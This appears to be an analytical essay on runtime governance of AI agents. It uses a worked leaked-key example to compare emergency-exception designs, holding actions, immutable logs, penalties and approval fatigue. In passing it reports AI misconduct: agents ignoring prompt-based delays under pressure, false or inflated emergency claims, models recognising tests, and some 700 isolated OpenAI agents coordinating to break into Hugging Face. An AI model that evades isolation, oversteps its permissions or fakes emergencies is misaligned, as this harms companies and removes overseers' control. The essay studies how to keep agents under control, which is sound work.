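Controls for software agents now do more than allow or deny each request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that can also pause an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll it back. Permissions expire, and an agent that delegates a task can pass on only part of its own authority. The component that makes these decisions takes less than 10 microseconds, so any real delay comes from consulting people. Tallam has tested that component but not the full system with live agents.

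Tallam's system is "fail-closed", meaning that an action does not proceed unless every relevant control confirms it. If a control does not respond, the action is blocked, even in an emergency.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a policy return both a decision and a set of obligations. The system could, for example, allow an urgent action but require a notification and an audit record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a more important distinction, between advisory reviews and gates. In an advisory review, a person can record a rejection while the agent remains able to act. With a gate, what the agent can do next depends on the person's decision. A mandated delay that consists of an instruction in the agent's prompt is closer to an advisory review, and the experiments on models under pressure suggest that the agent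 may not follow it for long.

Stopping an AI system is also an emergency action and raises the same question of authority. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping. None gave a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had coded independently, and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. That share probably overstates the problem, since a system that someone stops in time may never cause an incident worth recording. For most kinds of harm, the gap was mainly legal or institutional, such as the lack of someone with the authority to intervene, while for agents and physical harm it was mainly the lack of a technical means of stopping the system.

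The rules for resuming matter because a stop can last much longer than the danger. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, after a demonstration that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter that blocked the bypass. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by statute. The government had disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders could not judge whether the emergency justified nearly three weeks of disruption.

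### A leaked key at two in the morning

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's computer systems, and its changes to access take effect only after 24 hours so that staff can object. At 02:00 the agent reports that a key, a secret code that programs use to enter the systems, has leaked. It proposes to replace the key immediately and delete a database that the key exposes.

Replacing a key needlessly does 5 units of harm (H), mostly through brief outages, while leaving a stolen key in use for a day does 400 (L). By the earlier formula, the agent should replace the key if there is more than about a 1 percent chance that the leak is real. For deleting the database, H is 900 and L is 100, so the chance must be above 90 percent. If the true chance is 60 percent, the agent should replace the key and leave the database alone.

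The company has a duty officer who can answer in 20 minutes, or 1/72 of the delay. If the leak is real and losses accrue evenly, waiting for her would lose about 1.4 units for the database and 5.6 for the key.

Under ratification, the agent acts first and the officer rules 20 minutes later. If the agent replaced a key needlessly, she can switch the old one back on, and we assume that a fifth of the harm has happened by then, but she cannot restore a deleted database. Under a limit on uses, the agent has one emergency use left and must choose which action to use it on. The table gives the average harm, assuming that the agent acts whenever the rule allows it and that the officer always answers correctly.

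| Design | Replacing the key | Deleting the database | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exception | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Self-certification | 2 | 360 | 362 |
| Independent trigger (the officer decides first) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Ratification | 0.4 | 360 | 360 |
| One use, spent on the key | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| One use, spent on the deletion | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Later review | 2 | 360 | 362 |

Every design that lets the agent start the deletion alone does worse than having no exception. Later review gives the same result as self-certification because the database is gone before anyone looks at the log. Limiting the number of uses works well only if the agent picks the right action. If the agent can bundle both actions into one use, the total is again 362.

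The officer does far better in this example, but the example favors her, partly because it understates how quickly thieves use leaked keys. If half of the 400 units are lost in the first 20 minutes, the average loss is 120 units if the agent must ask her before replacing the key, and still 0.4 if the agent replaces it first and the replacement is ratified afterward.

Suppose she is also asleep and fails to answer one night in ten. If silence means the agent must wait, the average harm rises by 24 units for the key and 6 for the database. If silence means consent, it rises by 0.2 for the key and 36 for the database. So silence should count as consent for the key but not for the database, and a single fail-closed default would be wrong for the key. A company could avoid the conflict by treating a disabled key as the safe state, since disabling it removes the holder's access.

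### Sorting actions by what they can undo

The agent in the example should have asked to block outside connections to the database, not to delete it. A block would stop a theft without destroying any data. If a needless block does 30 units of harm over a full day, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of a real leak is above 23 percent. Once the block is in place, waiting to delete the database might do 2 units of harm instead of 100, which raises the threshold for immediate deletion from 90 percent to 99.8 percent. The deletion can then wait the ordinary 24 hours.

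Suppose the agent replaces the key, blocks the database and leaves the deletion in the queue, and the officer reviews the first two steps 20 minutes later. The average harm then falls below 2 units, compared with 4 when she decides everything first. Nobody has to make an irreversible decision at two in the morning, and if she doesn't answer, the database stays blocked.

This points to a tiered design. The company authorizes certain holding actions in advance, and the agent can take them immediately on its own claim of an emergency. These actions must be reversible, do little harm if the claim is false, and give the agent no new power. The last condition matters because someone who wanted the new key could fake a leak to get the agent to create one. The replacement should therefore go straight to the programs that need it, with the same permissions as the old key or fewer, and the agent should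 never see it.

The duty officer reviews each holding action soon afterward, much as a court must review urgent facial recognition under the EU AI Act. Irreversible actions keep the full delay unless someone or something other than the agent opens the exception. That could be the officer or a detector the agent does not control, such as an alert from the service that issued the key. The evidence must come from outside the agent's account. The officer, like an AI approver, should see the raw access records before the agent's explanation.

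Letting a holding action expire automatically can bring the danger back. A block that lapsed after an hour would expose the database again if the officer was asleep. The agent's authority to take further steps should lapse quickly, but the block itself can last up to 24 hours, the time any ordinary change would take. If nobody has answered after an hour, the request should go to a second person, and someone must decide well before the 24 hours are up whether to keep the block. The agent can recommend reopening the database but should not be able to do it alone, since whoever fooled it once may try again.

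A cap on the number of holding actions catches an agent that malfunctions or is being deliberately provoked. Once the agents reach the cap, further requests should go to the officer instead of waiting a day, so that a real emergency still gets attention. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because agents may coordinate. In the July 2026 incident that Perez describes, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined in breaking into the company Hugging Face.

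Any design depends on a log that the agent cannot edit. Before an action runs, the control system should record the evidence at that moment, the exact scope of the action and the name of the person responsible. Storing the log on a separate machine isn't enough if the agent's credentials also open that machine, and the same is true of backups. In an incident that Jarmak analyzes, an agent could reach both a live database and its recovery data, and a warning in its prompt did not remove that access. With a good backup out of the agent's reach, a mistaken deletion might do 45 units of harm instead of 900, which would lower its threshold from 90 percent to 31 percent.

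This design requires someone to classify hundreds of actions as reversible or irreversible before the first emergency, and whether an action is reversible depends on the system. Jarmak's advice for ordinary work also applies here. Authority should widen one step at a time within one class of action, so a good record with keys should not earn an agent more freedom with databases. Some actions should always need approval.

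### What a penalty could mean

In the earlier model, an actor is careful because it expects to pay K for a false claim. An AI agent has no money or career to lose. A company can describe a penalty in the prompt, but in the toner experiment a small fine made one AI model less compliant than no fine.

Taking away an agent's permissions after it falsely claims an emergency protects the company by preventing that agent from doing it again, whether or not the agent cares about losing them. But it doesn't deter the next agent. A fresh copy with the same weights and permissions will be just as likely to make a false claim. Developers can train a model not to make false claims, but training can only correct the ones somebody notices, and it might favor claims that are harder to catch. Most companies that use agents cannot retrain them.

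So K has to fall on people to mean anything. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the final say over a consequential action should belong to the deployer, the organization that authorizes the action and bears its consequences. The developer knows the model best but does not know the customer, the contract or the local law, and if given the final say would have "authority without consequence". Wang still wants developers and regulators to have strong authority over which dangerous capabilities reach the market.

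A fixed fine on the operator would work badly because the right penalty varies by action. Suppose the operator bears the loss from waiting and, as before, gains 10 units whenever it skips a delay. With an expected penalty of 1,000 per false emergency, the operator would skip the delay on the deletion only when the chance of a real emergency exceeded 90 percent, which is the right threshold. But the same penalty would keep it from replacing the key until the chance of a leak passed 71 percent. The right penalty for a needless key replacement is about 15.

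Making the operator pay for the actual harm would be simpler, because the amount would then adjust to the harm. The operator has to be liable both for acting when it should have waited and for waiting when it should have acted. An operator that pays customers for data its agent wrongly deletes, but nothing for data stolen during a delay, will tell its agents to wait, as the Texas hospitals did. Where the database holds only the company's own files, the company already bears both losses, so an outside penalty would only distort its choice.

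The harder case is a fault that the operator could not have found. Even Anthropic did not foresee how badly Mythos 5 would behave, so a customer would have had little chance of spotting the problem. Putting the whole loss on the customer seems unfair, and also inefficient because only the developer can repair the model. It would be reasonable to hold the operator responsible for the permissions it granted and the developer responsible for defects it knew about or should have found. Courts would still need the log to decide which caused the harm.

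### Emergencies faster than any approver

Some losses happen within seconds. The tiered design works for most of them because the agent can take a holding action without asking. If only an irreversible action would help and nobody can respond in time, the design allows the loss to happen.

Whether the rule reduces harm depends on how well the agent judges its own certainty. Suppose an agent reports a 95 percent chance that the database must be deleted immediately. If that figure is right, forbidding the deletion does an average of 95 units of harm and allowing it does 45, so the rule adds 50. But if the true chance is 50 percent, forbidding the deletion does 50 units of harm and allowing it does 450, so the rule prevents 400. The rule is worth having if more than one in nine of these confident claims is inflated in this way. The evidence so far gives developers little basis for promising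 a lower rate.

That could change, and the weapons directive shows one way to respond if it does. When a type of fast emergency is common enough to study, a company can test the agent's response to it, limit the targets and have a person supervise. The company can then approve that response in advance, even though it is irreversible. Only that response would be exempt from the delay, and the general rule would stay the same.

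### Approval by habit

An officer who receives ten false alarms a night will soon approve them without reading them. In the example, letting her make exceptions for the deletion is better than a 24-hour delay with no exceptions only if she wrongly approves fewer than about one in six false requests. Adding a second approver helps little if each assumes that the other has checked.

The best remedy is to ask her less often. Under the tiered design, the agent usually blocks the database and lets the deletion wait, so a request for immediate deletion is rare enough to get her attention. She should also have to do something that someone approving out of habit would get wrong, such as picking out the access record that shows the theft.

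The company can also plant false requests and count how many she approves, with a safeguard that keeps an approved test from running. Someone who approves one false request in six would reject all 20 planted ones only about 3 percent of the time. The trial of warning emails to hospital staff suggests that telling her about a mistake the same day might be enough. Like the models, she may learn to recognize the tests, so they have to look like the agent's ordinary requests. The agent should not know which ones are planted either.

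None of this works unless she has real power to refuse. If the staff who own the system can overrule her the next morning, or managers count every refusal as lost time, her decisions become advisory again.

### When the holding action does harm

Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it without permission because stopping is nearly always safe, though a needless stop can injure riders.

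Holding actions on computer systems have the same weakness. Blocking a shop's customer database for an hour is a nuisance, but blocking a hospital's patient records could delay treatment. If a needless block does 300 units of harm instead of 30, the threshold for imposing it rises from 23 percent to 75 percent, and in the example the agent should no longer impose it alone. The list of authorized holding actions therefore has to name particular systems. A general permission to "isolate affected databases" would cover the hospital's patient records as well as a test copy that nobody uses.

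False alarms also add up. An agent that is right about only 9 percent of its claims may justifiably replace the key each time, but it may block the database only if a thief could copy everything before the officer answers. Otherwise, the agent should ask her.

An attacker may trigger the block on purpose, since anyone who can make an agent believe that a key has leaked can shut down a company's systems without breaking into them, just as a false proof could delay withdrawals from a rollup. Gallego similarly worries that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons, because US forces might lose access to an ally's bases after an accident. The cap on holding actions and a quick review both limit this kind of attack. But the company still accepts some disruption in exchange for protection against theft, and for a few systems the protection won't be worth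 the disruption. Those systems should have no automatic block, and instead have a person on duty who can answer within a minute or two.

### Actions with no exception

An agent should have no emergency exception for a few actions, including editing the log, destroying the last backup and extending its own permissions. The Senate committee's draft would similarly place a categorical ban on using autonomy or AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The objection is that a fixed wait will eventually do great harm, as Compound's users could have argued in 2021.

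This argument has less force here, because Compound's timelock bound everyone, whereas a delay on an agent binds only the agent. If attackers are in the system and the only remedy is to widen the agent's permissions, the duty officer can widen them herself or do the work by hand. If that takes her two hours, a real emergency with an L of 100 causes a loss of about 8 units instead of 100.

This reply holds only if she still knows how. As agents take over routine work, fewer people will have replaced a key or restored a database themselves, and the two hours could become ten. Perez wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI, and a company can keep them usable by having staff do the emergency procedures by hand a few times a year.

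The person who may invoke an emergency exception also has to know that acting is her job. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a subway station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and a few tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Any rider was allowed to press the button, but no particular rider was responsible for doing so.
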